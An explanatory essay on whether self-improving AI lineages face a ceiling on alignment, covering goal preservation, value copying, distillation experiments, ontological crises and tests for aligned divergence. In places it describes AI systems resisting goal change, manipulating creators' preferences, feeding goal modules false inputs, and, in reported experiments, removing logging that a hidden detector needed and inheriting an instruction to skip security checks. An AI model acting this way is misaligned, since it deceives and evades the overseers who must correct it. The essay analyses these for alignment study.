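# Is there an upper bound on how aligned a self-improving AI can be?

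## What an upper bound on alignment would mean

AI alignment is the effort to build artificial intelligence systems whose values and behaviour serve what their makers care about. Some systems do this better than others, so alignment comes in degrees. Whether it has an upper bound is mostly a question about self-improvement, which means an AI changing itself or building a more capable AI to replace it. The statistician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, writing that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines". It remained a thought experiment for decades, but Conitzer (2026) reports in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that AI companies are now starting to pursue it.

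A creator is a human or AI that builds an agent, and the agent it builds is its successor. Successors that descend from one first agent form a lineage. The humans who start the lineage are its first creator, and the lineage is meant to serve their values. Fidelity is how closely a successor's values match its creator's. It is highest when they match exactly, and any difference is called divergence. An upper bound, or ceiling, is a level of alignment that no successor can exceed, whatever anyone does.

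As early as 2007, Omohundro asked in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* whether self-improving systems would behave as intended "even after many generations of self-improvement". He answered in part that the agents would have their own reasons to keep their goals fixed.

### Why an agent would try to keep its goals

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that almost any sufficiently advanced system would improve its abilities and protect its goals from change. He called each of these tendencies a drive, meaning that it will be there unless the designers explicitly counteract it.

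The argument depends on how an agent evaluates a change to itself. Suppose it chooses actions by a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number for how desirable it is. Rewriting its own code is one more action, so the agent judges the rewrite by how well the resulting future scores on its *present* utility function. A version of itself with other goals would spend that future pursuing them instead. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk about the paper, Omohundro (2009) imagines a book-loving agent that acquires the goal of burning books, through a mutation or at the suggestion of a malicious arsonist, which a book lover would consider about as bad as a modification could be. The argument also applies to goals that aren't admirable. The chess robot in *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) would resist a change that made it value checkers as well, because it would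 then play less chess.

Omohundro allows three exceptions, which all arise because the utility function is physically stored in the machine. If the function rewards having a particular value in its own storage slot, the agent should overwrite it. If the function takes up a lot of memory, the agent might delete parts it never expects to use. And an agent in a conflict might give itself a real desire for revenge and show its rivals the new code, since a threat it is sure to carry out is a good deterrent. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* adds other cases, such as a system so poor that it accepts payment to care about a marketer's products. In all of these cases, the agent uses its old goals to decide whether to make the change.

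Omohundro's argument gives the agent a reason to want an accurate copy, but it doesn't establish whether the agent can make one. That reason can also be outweighed, because an agent that cares about outcomes has no separate reason to care whether its successor resembles it. Suppose a successor with identical goals would achieve 100 units, as the present agent counts them, while a more capable successor with slightly different goals would achieve 120 on the same count. By Omohundro's reasoning, the agent should then build the successor with different goals.

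### The claim and its two conclusions

The case for a limit on the alignment of self-improving AI has three steps:

1. Self-improvement changes the agent.
2. An agent cannot copy its values exactly into an agent that differs from it.
3. So every successor diverges from its creator.

This argument is a reconstruction. Different writers hold different parts of it, and no single author seems to have defended the whole. The first premise is true almost by definition, but it establishes little, because an agent can change without changing its values, for example by getting a faster chip. The argument depends mainly on the second premise. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) defends something close to it, arguing that errors of approximation, estimation and optimisation guarantee that a trained system deviates systematically from the intended objective, however well its developers specify that objective.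 That argument concerns human developers training an AI. Extending it to an AI that builds its own successor requires a further assumption, whose plausibility depends on which parts of an AI's values anyone can copy.

People draw opposite conclusions from premises like these. One is that alignment cannot be perfect. Minai (2025), in *Position Paper*, argues this about powerful general agents, whether or not they build successors. He thinks the most anyone can achieve "even in principle" is what he calls bounded alignment, where almost everyone the agent affects finds its behaviour almost always acceptable, though not necessarily optimal. He would expect no more of such an agent than of well-behaved humans and trained animals.

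The other conclusion is that alignment has no ceiling, because exact likeness to the creator was the wrong measure. *Maximum Entropy Morality Metaplastic Constitutionalism And The Dynamic Virtues* (2026) gives this some support. It proposes that designers aim an AI at preserving the conditions under which moral philosophy can keep developing, and that the AI spread its confidence over many value systems and update as new moral arguments and experiences arrive. A successor built this way would be failing at its job if it kept its creator's exact views after encountering a better argument. The proposal falls well short of showing that alignment has no ceiling, which would also require that the improvement never run out. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad also leave room for divergence by defining the problem as aligning AI with "an appropriate set of values", which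 need not be the creator's.

So the two camps may mean different things by "alignment". Any divergence lowers alignment if the word means fidelity. But if it means serving what the creator cares about, someone has to show that a given divergence does harm, which requires a test to tell good differences from bad ones.

### Three things "upper bound" could mean

The claim "there is an upper bound" is ambiguous even after we choose what to measure. We can record the alignment of each successor in a lineage on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect.

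The levels might run 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, 15/16 and so on, each step halving the remaining gap. No successor reaches 1, but the lineage passes every level below 1 if it goes on long enough. The seventh successor is above 0.99 and the tenth is above 0.999. The only bound here is 1, the top of the scale. *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* describes a hoped-for process of roughly this sort, which starts from imperfect goals and moves towards full alignment.

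The levels might instead run 0.45, 0.675, 0.7875, 0.84375, halving the gap to 0.9 each time. Most people would call a limit below perfection a ceiling, but this sequence alone doesn't establish one, because a lineage that stalls at 0.9 might have had a poor design. Showing a ceiling requires an argument that covers every possible lineage and explains what stops all of them at the same place.

Or the scale might have no top, with levels that run 1, 2, 3 and so on forever. "Perfectly aligned" would then make no more sense than "perfectly long". Every AI could have a better successor, so falling short of a maximum would not be a defect.

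A numerical bound on alignment can come from the choice of scale. Replacing each level *x* in the series 1, 2, 3, 4, ... with *x*/(*x* + 1) gives 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5, ... in the same order, so a scale with no top now looks exactly like one on which perfection is never reached. The two cases differ in whether "perfect" describes anything. It does for fidelity, since an exact match is a definite state. It is much less clear that it does for service to what the creator cares about, and Minai himself denies that there is any unique set of values or preferences to align with. His denial is slightly awkward, because without a definite target it's hard to say what his bounded agents fall short of. A ceiling at 0.9 likewise means something only if one can describe a better-aligned successor and then show that nobody could ever build it.

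The claim that no copy is exact establishes only that fidelity never equals 1. The decimals 3.1, 3.14, 3.141 and so on never equal pi, but their error shrinks toward zero. Likewise, every successor could have some gap without there being a minimum gap that they all share. A ceiling below 1 requires another premise, that no copying method can reduce the error below some fixed amount greater than zero.

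Minai offers a candidate for that missing premise. He argues that a useful general agent needs autonomy, creativity, self-motivation and lifelong learning, among other things, and that these same attributes would let it deceive, disobey and do harm. Safety therefore trades off against usefulness, and an ideal agent has to compromise on safety. He may well be partly right, but this doesn't yet establish an upper bound on alignment, because an agent that can deceive may not be inclined to. Minai also doesn't quantify the trade-off. An agent whose behaviour is acceptable in all but one case in a billion would satisfy "almost always" and still be bounded in his sense.

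Researchers also disagree about how much the difference between 0.999 and 1 matters. *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility* models alignment as a communication problem in which the parties exchange information until they approximately agree with high probability, so it never requires an exact match. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) argues that small gaps are worth worrying about, because in its toy models catastrophic outcomes remain possible even when researchers can enforce strong guarantees. One example scores a restaurant on meals prepared and customer satisfaction. The score rises with both, as it should, yet the highest physically possible score requires giving up customer satisfaction completely. If this carries over to real systems, a small error in values could still cause a large loss in results, so even alignment that follows the sequence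 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 is less reassuring than it looks.

### Aligned with which creator

All of this assumed that alignment has a single target. A lineage of AIs has at least two, the immediate creator and the first creator, and an AI can be aligned with one and not at all with the other.

Suppose some librarians want an AI that gets books to readers, but their training process produces one that values full shelves and refuses to lend anything. It builds a successor and copies its values perfectly, and each successor does the same. Fidelity is 1 at every step, but alignment with the librarians starts low and stays there, while each generation gets better at keeping books on the shelves. If Omohundro is right, the problem is worse, because an agent that protects its goals protects mistaken ones just as carefully. Now suppose one successor comes out different and values reading. It is better aligned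 with the librarians than its predecessors were, even though it scores badly on fidelity to the AI that built it.

Perfect copying is therefore not enough for alignment with the first creator, and in a lineage that starts off wrong it actively gets in the way. A proof that exact copying is impossible would put no ceiling on how well some later successor could serve the humans who began the chain. (It would leave open how small errors add up over many steps, which is a real problem for lineages that start off right.)

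The first step matters so much because humans may not get another. Conitzer argues that if people fully automate alignment research, creating the automated researcher is the last alignment work they do, and once the process runs without them, the initial system is either aligned with humanity or it isn't. He allows one exception, an AI that could simulate human beings faithfully enough to keep getting something like human input, but he notes that nobody can build this now. Referring to a "first creator" also leaves out some disagreement, because a lineage affects more people than those who start it. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) separates direct from social alignment for this reason, and a system could do well on one and badly on the other.

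### Whether general intelligence itself sets a ceiling

The boldest argument for a limit attributes divergence to general intelligence and doesn't mention copying. *General intelligence and the limits of assured alignment*, a short summary of a 2025 article in the *Journal of Experimental and Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a system on its way to general intelligence becomes able to explore by itself, adapt to what it finds and develop goals, and that these abilities carry it away from human norms. It calls the divergence "not a design flaw, but a logical consequence" of the properties that make the intelligence open-ended, which would mean that better engineering couldn't remove it.

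But the summary is more cautious in its preceding sentence, where these abilities "may inherently lead" to divergence. That possibility does not make divergence a logical consequence. *The General Constraining Arguments of Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), a preprint that appears to make the same argument, concludes only that runaway intelligence beyond reliable control "cannot be excluded".

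Dolgikh (2024), in *The Trap of Presumed Equivalence*, works through a closely related argument in more detail. Let Ω measure how well a variant of a system succeeds in its environment. Let V be all the variants it could try, and V_R the smaller set that remains after somebody imposes outside restrictions. Then

max Ω over V ≥ max Ω over V_R,

because a search of a smaller set can't turn up a better best option. Dolgikh infers that the most successful systems will be those that evolve with few outside constraints. Past a certain level such systems form their own intents, adjust them in the light of what works, and reinterpret the broad imperative (survival, for instance) that guides their development. Artificial systems also change much faster than biological ones. He therefore writes the distance between human and artificial minds as a starting gap plus a term that depends on the difference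 in their rates of progress, and expects it to keep growing.

The inequality is sound but supports less than Dolgikh needs. Its two sides are equal whenever the best variant is in the permitted set. For example, a delivery robot's best route may well stay the same when the robot is forbidden to run people over. Where a restriction does make a difference, it lowers Ω, which measures success in the environment. That would limit how capable an aligned system can be, not how aligned it can be. The growing distance has a similar problem, since it measures difference from human minds rather than harm to what humans care about. Dolgikh considers an intelligence that remains benevolent as it moves away from us, and warns only that it might not behave as we like or expect. He calls his arguments "semi-formal" and the divergence a conjecture, which seems about right.

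He does support the claim that alignment can't be guaranteed. *Beyond the Imitation Game*, a plain-language account of his paper, says that once a system forms its own intent, no feasible procedure can guarantee that its outlook stays consistent with human values. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) likewise argues that general guarantees are unavailable even when people can specify the target. Both claims are serious, but neither sets an upper bound, because an outcome can occur without being guaranteed. For example, no procedure guarantees that a fair coin will land heads ten times in a row, but it does so about once in every 1,024 attempts.

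*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on recognising better successors that doesn't cap how good a successor can be. Suppose an automatic gate must approve or reject each proposed successor. No gate that always reaches a decision can approve every improvement and nothing else. The proof starts from an agent that fails some simple test and constructs a candidate that runs the gate on itself. If the gate approves, the candidate fails the test too, so the gate has approved a non-improvement. If the gate rejects, the candidate passes, so a better successor exists and the gate has rejected it. A gate can still avoid every false approval if it rejects some real improvements.

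To establish a ceiling, someone would have to show that every possible successor has an error of at least some fixed size, and none of these arguments does. The missing guarantee is a problem even without a ceiling. Moser and colleagues also construct a chain of updates in which the score that the gate can measure rises at every step while the true score falls, so the creators of such a lineage could measure 1/2, 3/4 and 7/8 as it got worse.

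## Which parts of an AI's values can be copied

The premise that no agent can copy its values exactly into a different agent sounds odd when applied to software. A language model, which learns from large amounts of text to produce more, consists of code and a long list of numbers called weights, which are set during training. Whatever lasting values the model has must come from the code and weights. Anyone with access to both can duplicate them bit for bit and compare the files to confirm that nothing changed, which nobody can do with a brain.

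### How long a perfect copy could last

Stored data decays, for instance when a cosmic ray flips a bit, but redundancy makes lasting errors very rare. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte, which is 8 trillion bits, and each bit has a 1 in 10 billion chance of flipping on a given day. A single copy would pick up about 800 errors a day.

Now suppose the owner stores every bit three times and resets all three once a day to whatever value the majority holds. An error lasts only if at least two of the three flip on the same day, which has a probability of about 3*p*². That would still corrupt about 88,000 bits over a billion years. With five copies of each bit, at least three would have to flip on the same day, so the probability falls to about 10*p*³. The chance of any lasting error in a billion years is then about 1 in 34,000.

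This assumes that the copies fail independently. An earthquake could destroy all five at once, so a careful owner would also keep complete backups in different places. If five sites each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing their backup on a given day, and replace a lost backup by the next day, the chance that all five lose theirs on the same day at some point in a billion years is about 1 in 2,700.

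Figures like these support an argument that advanced AI would make it possible to lock in values, that is, to fix the goals of a powerful institution for millions or even trillions of years. Human institutions drift partly because their founders die and new members want different things. An institution run by AIs could store the complete minds it started with. If a working copy's values shifted after years of new experience, the other copies could switch it off and restart it from the backup. Nobody would need to know where in the file the values are, because the backup includes everything.

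The argument is about what's feasible, and it assumes that somebody supplies electricity and replaces old machines throughout, and that no rival is strong enough to destroy the institution. Backups also don't protect the institution from bad reasoning. Suppose it wants to make people happy and is persuaded by a mistaken argument that a certain drug would double their happiness. Its stored goal would stay intact while it spent its resources on something else. It could ban any reasoning that might lead to such mistakes, but this would probably end moral philosophy. The ban might also hold back technology, since people often have to settle philosophical questions to use a new technology safely.

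Even a perfect copy of an AI can have a different goal from the original. Suppose an AI wants the shop it manages to make as much money as possible, and it copies itself to run a second shop across the road. The two files are identical, but each AI wants its own shop to do well, so they compete. This happens because the goal refers to the agent that has it, and copying changes which agent that is. A goal that doesn't refer to the agent, such as getting books to readers, stays the same when copied.

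### Improvements that leave the weights alone

Restoring a backup of an agent also restores its old abilities. A self-improving agent has to change something, so the premise depends on whether it can change the parts that limit its abilities without altering the parts that carry its values.

Faster hardware comes closest to doing this. The same code and weights produce the same answers sooner, apart from small differences in rounding. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A new chip that adds numbers in a different order can change which word the AI picks next when two are almost equally likely, though engineers can avoid this by making the chip follow the old order. If an AI's values change with experience, they will also change sooner if it gets through a year of experience in a day.

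Tools and memory also leave the weights unchanged, but they affect what the model reads and what it can do, which seems to matter quite a lot. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) tests four widely used models, first on multiple-choice questions and then as agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions in a software environment. Both formats present the same value conflicts, yet each model's priorities differed strikingly between the two. The full benchmark has 4,335 tasks in 394 environments, and each task forces a choice between values.

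It's hard to say how much of this is a change in values. People also answer a questionnaire one way and act differently when the situation comes up, and we don't usually conclude that they have two sets of values. But identical weights shouldn't much reassure a creator who cares about what its successor *does*. *Agent-ValueBench* suggests that the work of aligning agents is moving from the model towards the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. If so, an AI that gives itself a new harness changes something that matters for alignment, even though its weights stay the same.

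An AI worried about its values could still improve a lot through cautious changes. It could buy better chips, run more copies of itself for short jobs and delete them afterwards, and train narrow programs for tasks like checking proofs. It could also test each change and undo any that went wrong. So the premise is too strong as a claim about all self-improvement, but it is more plausible for improvements that alter or replace the weights.

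### Further training

Training changes a model's weights a little at a time so that its outputs score better on some objective. Current models don't store their values in a separate section of weights that a developer could lock while changing the rest. The old weights remain available as a backup, but the successor doesn't run on them.

An AI also can't preserve its values simply by training its successor on the objective its developers used. The objective is a rule for scoring behaviour, and a model can come to pursue any goal that led to high-scoring behaviour during training. Natural selection, for example, favoured organisms that left many descendants, but it produced humans who want food and sex, and who mostly didn't start trying to maximise their number of descendants when they learned about evolution. An AI in the same position could copy its training objective perfectly, but that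 objective wouldn't describe the AI's own goals. To pass those goals on, the AI would first have to find out what they are, which requires solving much of the problem human researchers now face in interpreting models.

### Distillation and the number experiments

In distillation, a developer trains a new model, the student, on the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that the student can learn more than those outputs display, which they called subliminal learning. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiments on models with public weights and looked for the conditions under which the effect occurs.

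Nief and colleagues told a teacher model to love a particular animal, such as cats, and to think about it all the time. They then asked the teacher to continue sequences of three-digit numbers, and threw out any reply containing anything except numbers and separators. They kept 10,000 of the remaining replies for each dataset and trained a student model on them without the instruction about the animal. They then gave the student each of 50 prompts 100 times to see how often it named the animal as its favourite.

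The preference sometimes transferred. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, originally gave "wolf" in 8.9% of its answers, and training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher raised this to as much as 50.4% under the model's standard instructions. According to Nief and colleagues, Cloud and colleagues had already found the effect in an open model for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes. Nief and colleagues also found it for eagles, owls and wolves. They found no effect for dolphins, and noisier results for favourite trees and bands.

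But the transfer was fragile. It depended on LoRA, a cheap training method that freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. If *W*₀ is one of the model's original tables of weights, the student uses

*W* = *W*₀ + (α/*r*)*BA*,

where *B* and *A* are much smaller tables, α controls the size of the correction, and the rank *r* limits how complicated it can be. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, a correction of rank 8 has 65,536 adjustable numbers, while the full table has about 16.8 million. The share of "wolf" answers was 1.0% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. When the researchers trained all the weights directly, the effect disappeared. They also found no sign of it in another model, Llama 3.1.

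The preference also depended on the system prompt, a standing instruction that the model reads before each conversation. In one setup, the researchers trained the student with a prompt that identified it as ChatGPT. The student answered "wolf" 97.9% of the time under that prompt, but 0.9% of the time when the prompt identified it as Qwen, with the same weights. The researchers could also apply the LoRA correction only at particular words, and for students trained under the Qwen prompt to prefer cats or eagles, applying it only at the word "Qwen" recovered most of the effect.

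Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA. They make a good case for the models they tested, but Cloud and colleagues found their most consistent results in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. The scoring is also a bit crude. Student models whose teachers favored wolves often chose "wolverine", which counted as a miss.

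An AI building a successor can't rely on harmless training data to pass on only the traits it intends, because preferences can pass through data that has nothing to do with them. A test under one prompt may also reveal very little about how the same model behaves under another. A creator that wanted its successor to love wolves and tested it under the ChatGPT prompt would have measured almost perfect fidelity. The experiments don't measure how well deliberate copying works, because a creator trying to pass on its values would presumably use examples that involve them. The teacher and student also started from the same model, so the results are weak evidence about students with a different design.

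### When the successor has a different model of the world

An AI's weights generally won't fit a successor with a new architecture, because the computation is arranged differently. The AI can copy over a written statement of its goals or examples of its behaviour, but the successor may interpret them using different concepts.

Putting an AI's goals in a separate module, which stays untouched while the AI upgrades everything else, might not avoid this problem, because the module needs information from the rest of the system. For example, a module that gives points for every book on loan needs data on which books are on loan. If the AI replaces its model of the world with one that has no such category, the module will be intact but have nothing to score.

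De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this kind of problem an ontological crisis. An ontology here is the set of possible states in an agent's model of its environment. He imagines an agent that learned classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, where atoms aren't clearly defined objects, so its goal refers to things that its new model may not contain.

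De Blanc proposes a way to translate the goal. Call the old ontology *O*₀ and the new one *O*₁. The utility function *U* gives a number to each state in *O*₀ but none to the states in *O*₁. He therefore constructs a map φ, which takes each new state and assigns probabilities to the old states it might correspond to. The value of a new state *s* is the average value of those old states, weighted by their probabilities:

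*U*₁(*s*) = Σ φ(*t* | *s*) *U*(*t*), summed over the old states *t*.

To choose φ, he also constructs a map in the other direction and looks for a pair of maps that lets each model approximate the other's predictions. If the agent translates a new state into the old ontology, predicts the result of an action there, and translates that result back, it should get roughly what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in reverse, and the two models should also agree about what the agent's sensors will show. A computer starts with random maps and repeatedly makes small changes that reduce the total mismatch.

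In his test case, an agent wants to stand at the right end of a corridor. It believes the corridor has four squares, and it can tell only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then discovers that there are five squares. The best map from ten runs of the search matches the new ends to the old ends, the new second square to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. It divides the new middle square almost evenly between the old second square (0.503) and the old third (0.496). The right end therefore gets a value of 1 and every other square gets 0, so the goal is preserved exactly.

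A different goal would not be copied as accurately. Suppose the agent had wanted to stand on the second square, so that its old values were 0, 1, 0, 0. Under the same map, the five new squares get the values 0, 1, 0.503, 0, 0. The middle square is worth about half as much as the second, though nothing in the old goal implied this. The map in the other direction sends the old second square mostly to the new second square (0.715) and partly to the new middle square (0.270). If the agent translates its old second square into the new ontology and back, it returns to the same square with probability only 0.851, and each further translation could lose more.

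The problem doesn't depend on the details of this search. Suppose a library's AI has a model in which every book is either on the shelf or on loan, and its goal is worth 1 point for each book on loan. It builds a successor that can distinguish loans that people read from loans that they leave on the bedside table. One old state has split into two, and the successor has to choose between two plans:

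| Plan | Loans that people read | Loans that nobody reads | Old score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| B | 40 | 50 | 90 |

If an unread loan is still worth 1 point, plan B beats plan A by 90 to 60. If it is worth nothing, plan A wins by 60 to 40. More generally, if a read loan is worth 1 point and an unread loan is worth *w*, plan B scores 40 + 50*w*, which is more than plan A's 60 whenever *w* is above 0.4. The old goal doesn't specify *w*, because the old model had no way to represent the difference between read and unread loans.

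De Blanc's method would most naturally match both kinds of loan to the old state "on loan" and give each of them 1 point. But it matches states by their predictions, which takes no account of why the librarians wanted to lend books. They would probably prefer plan A. They might also say that they had never thought about it, in which case there may be no fact about which successor has the *same* goal as its creator. Fidelity is easier to define precisely when both agents describe the world in the same terms. When they don't, an exact match may be undefined, and calling the successor's choice a copying error assumes that the old goal already settled the question.

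Changing an agent's ontology doesn't always damage its goal. The corridor agent kept its original goal, and physicists can still define temperature in quantum theory. De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large ontologies. It also assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same, which a new architecture might well change.

He considers avoiding the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings, which can keep their meaning when the ontology changes. He finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the world, and the agent might manipulate the readings. For example, the library's AI could earn a perfect score by tampering with the loan counter.

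### Encoding values into something smarter

Some people defend the premise with a broader claim, that nobody can encode values into something smarter than themselves. Their main reason is that the smarter system may be able to deceive its builder about its real goals. Reading the system's code may not help much, since even human programmers often learn more about a program by running it than by reading it.

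This is a good reason to doubt that a creator could *check* its successor's values, but a poor reason to doubt that it could pass them on. A successor has a motive to hide its goals only if they already differ from the ones its creator intended, so the encoding must have failed earlier for some other reason. There are also clear counterexamples to the general claim. Programmers built chess engines that beat every human player, and the engines still aim for checkmate as their programmers defined it. (Checkmate is far easier to define than human values, so this shouldn't reassure anyone very much.)

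Defenders of the claim also point to biology. Mammals don't have the values of fish, and children often give up their parents' values. But fish never tried to pass their values on to mammals, and parents can't edit a child's brain. These examples show that values change when nobody has a reliable way to copy them, but they don't rule out that such a way could exist.

The argument about safeguards is stronger. Suppose an AI protects the module that holds its goals so that no successor can alter it. A capable successor could leave the module alone and feed it a simulation in which everything is going well. This doesn't require malice, since a planner searching for ways to raise the module's score might find that false inputs are the easiest. The goal would be copied perfectly but would no longer guide what the system does in the world. So a creator has to preserve both the goal and its connection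 to the successor's behaviour, and the connection is harder to verify by comparing files. This doesn't mean that nobody could verify it, or that a creator could never have other grounds for trusting a successor.

### What each kind of improvement preserves

The premise holds for only some kinds of improvement. The entries below on further training and new architectures are based mainly on how those methods work, because the experiments described here don't measure how much of a model's values survives them.

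| Improvement | Preserved exactly | Preserved approximately | Not preserved, or not guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster hardware | Code and weights | Individual answers, if the new chip rounds differently | The pace at which experience changes the agent |
| More copies | Code, weights and goals about the world in general | Individual answers, if the copies run on different chips | Goals that refer to the agent itself |
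| Added tools or memory | Weights | Behaviour in tasks that don't use the additions | The priorities that the agent's actions reveal |
| Further training | The old weights, but only as a backup | Behaviour that the training has little effect on | Preferences unrelated to the training data |
| Distillation into a new model | The teacher's outputs, as training data | Behaviour that those outputs display, in similar contexts | The teacher's weights, and its behaviour in other contexts |
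| New architecture | The written statement of a goal | Goals whose terms have clear counterparts in the new ontology | The old weights, and the value of distinctions that the old ontology lacked |

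## What separates aligned divergence from misaligned divergence

A library AI that learns to distinguish borrowed books that get read from those that don't has to decide what an unread loan is worth, which its old goal doesn't specify. The answer it picks may be harmless, or even an improvement. A divergence is aligned if it still serves what the creator cares about, and misaligned if it doesn't. There are at least five candidate tests for telling the two apart, and they give different results in some fairly ordinary cases.

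Four cases at one library illustrate most of the disagreements. The librarians play the creator, and an AI that has just improved itself plays the successor.

1. The librarians want books back on time and have always posted reminder letters. The successor learns that almost nobody opens the letters, so it sends text messages.
2. The librarians count a loan to someone without a permanent address as half a loan. The successor counts it as a whole one.
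3. The librarians want the library to improve its readers' wellbeing. The successor comes to read "wellbeing" as "reported satisfaction", the score that readers give in a survey.
4. The librarians have never let anyone keep a record of who borrowed what. The successor spends months persuading them that privacy matters less than they thought, and they approve a system that tracks every reader.

### Loss by the creator's own values

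The outcome test measures the damage. Let *U*(*x*) be the value of the future that *x* brings about, according to the creator's present values. The divergence costs the creator

*L* = *U*(faithful successor) − *U*(actual successor),

where the faithful successor has all the new abilities and exactly the creator's values. The divergence is aligned if *L* is zero, or small enough for the creator not to mind.

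Whether the successor looks better or worse depends on what it is compared with. Suppose the library scores 80 if the old AI stays in charge, 120 under the actual successor and 130 under a faithful one. The upgrade gains 40 points, so the librarians should prefer it to no upgrade, but they still lose 10 points because of the divergence.

Under this test, a difference in values matters only if it leads to worse decisions. If a successor cares a little more about poetry than the librarians do, but never makes a worse decision because of it, *L* is zero. A tiny difference with terrible results does matter, though a measure of fidelity would score it as nearly perfect.

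Its weakness is that it takes the creator's values as they are, mistakes included. Suppose one lending plan reaches only 100 people, all with addresses, while another reaches 70 people with addresses and 50 without. The librarians give people without addresses half weight, so they count the second plan as 70 + 25 = 95 and prefer the first. The successor counts the second plan as 120 and chooses it. The successor is therefore judged misaligned for treating people equally, because its choice scores 5 points lower by the librarians' values.

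### Acceptance, now and after reflection

Under the endorsement test, a divergence is aligned if the creator would accept it when fully informed about the change and its consequences. The test doesn't require a written utility function, and the creator can want its own values to change. For example, librarians who suspect they are unfair to some readers could welcome a fairer successor, even though the outcome test counts the fairness as a loss.

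But the successor may itself have produced the acceptance. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that if alignment means only satisfying people's expressed preferences, that definition can't distinguish a system that respects their agency from one that gets compliance by shaping what they want.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) states the problem formally. In the standard model of AI decision-making, a Markov decision process, one reward function *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) scores each step from a state *s* to a state *s*′ by way of an action *a*. The paper replaces it with a family of reward functions *R*_θ, where θ represents what the person cares about at the time, and lets the AI's actions change θ. The same step can then receive two different scores:

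*R*_θ(*s*, *a*, *s*′) ≠ *R*_θ′(*s*, *a*, *s*′).

For example, the librarians might value the better recommendations that tracking allows at 10 points. Before the successor influences them, they put the loss of privacy at −30, so tracking scores −20. Afterwards they put it at −5, so tracking scores +5. More information about tracking wouldn't settle which score to use, because the librarians may know all the facts both times. The paper also argues that existing alignment techniques may systematically reward questionable influence in settings like this.

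Under idealised endorsement, a divergence is judged by the creator's idealised values instead of its present reaction. Idealised values are what someone would value if they were better informed and had reflected carefully. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" extends the idea to humanity as a whole. By this standard, removing a prejudice can count as aligned while the creator still objects, and the creator's approval may not count if it wouldn't survive a few weeks of thought.

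But nobody can carry out the reflection in full, so somebody has to predict how it would end. The successor may be the best predictor available, but it has an obvious conflict of interest and could also be sincerely wrong. *Value drift threat models*, an essay on how an AI's values might change as it builds successors, suggests that an AI might notice its values shifting and attribute the shift to correct moral reasoning, as our society does with its change of mind about slavery. We are surely right about slavery, but an AI whose values had merely drifted would be just as confident that it was right.

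Researchers have a smaller version of this problem with people. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) asks which preference an AI should follow when someone's moral preferences change significantly over time. If the person has stopped deliberating over all the information in front of them, the AI should perhaps ignore the change. If their later answers reflect better-formed preferences, it should follow them. The bare fact that someone changed their mind doesn't show which of these happened. (It may also be that careful reflection has no single result, which would be a deeper problem for the test.)

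### Permission, visibility and reversal

A divergence passes the process test, regardless of what changed, if someone with the authority to approve it did so and people can see the change and undo it.

Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of systems that revise their own methods of improvement. They hold that alignment allows authorised changes in what humans require, but not "a unilateral redefinition of success by the improver". When a system revises its improvement procedure, they would check whether the revision preserves authorised goals and constraints, or changes them only with human authorisation. A candidate may propose a new safeguard, but it shouldn't be the only one to approve it. They recommend putting final approval, and the power to restore an earlier version, outside anything the candidate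 can modify.

People can apply this test without first agreeing about ethics, and it helps them fix mistakes later. It is closely related to corrigibility, an AI's cooperation with authorised correction. But visibility and reversal require more than a log and a backup. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment in which a candidate was meant to stop making false claims about its use of tools. Instead, it removed the logging that a hidden detector needed and left the behaviour unchanged.

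They also describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno in which contaminated test tasks led a self-improving system to add a standing instruction telling its task agent to skip a security check on websites. Later versions inherited the instruction, which survived further rounds of improvement even when those rounds used clean tasks. It disappeared in a run on tasks that explicitly penalised the vulnerability.

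The main objection to this test is that people can authorise terrible things. A disastrous plan would pass if the librarians approved it with complete records and a working backup, while a successor would fail if it dropped the librarians' prejudice without asking them.

### Same ends, different beliefs

One might instead look inside the agent. In the standard theory of rational choice, an agent picks the action *a* with the highest expected value,

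Σ *P*(*o* | *a*) *U*(*o*), summed over the possible outcomes *o*.

*P* represents the agent's beliefs about what its actions will lead to, and *U* represents its ends. Under the structure test, a divergence is aligned if only the beliefs and the chosen means have changed. The successor that switches to text messages has the same *U* and a better *P*, so it should serve the librarians' ends better, as the librarians themselves would judge it. If the librarians could read *P* and *U* directly, they could confirm this without predicting outcomes.

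The test misses false beliefs, which can do as much harm as bad goals. The institution that fell for a bad argument about a happiness drug would pass, because its goals never changed.

The deeper difficulty is that we often can't tell beliefs from ends by looking at behaviour. Suppose one AI assigns 1 point to any book that somebody reads, and believes that a person without an address has a 50% chance of reading a book they borrow. Another AI is certain that the person will read the book, but assigns only half a point to their reading it. Both give the loan an expected value of 0.5, so they make the same decisions. The librarians' prejudice could lie in their beliefs or in their ends, and we couldn't tell which from their lending history.

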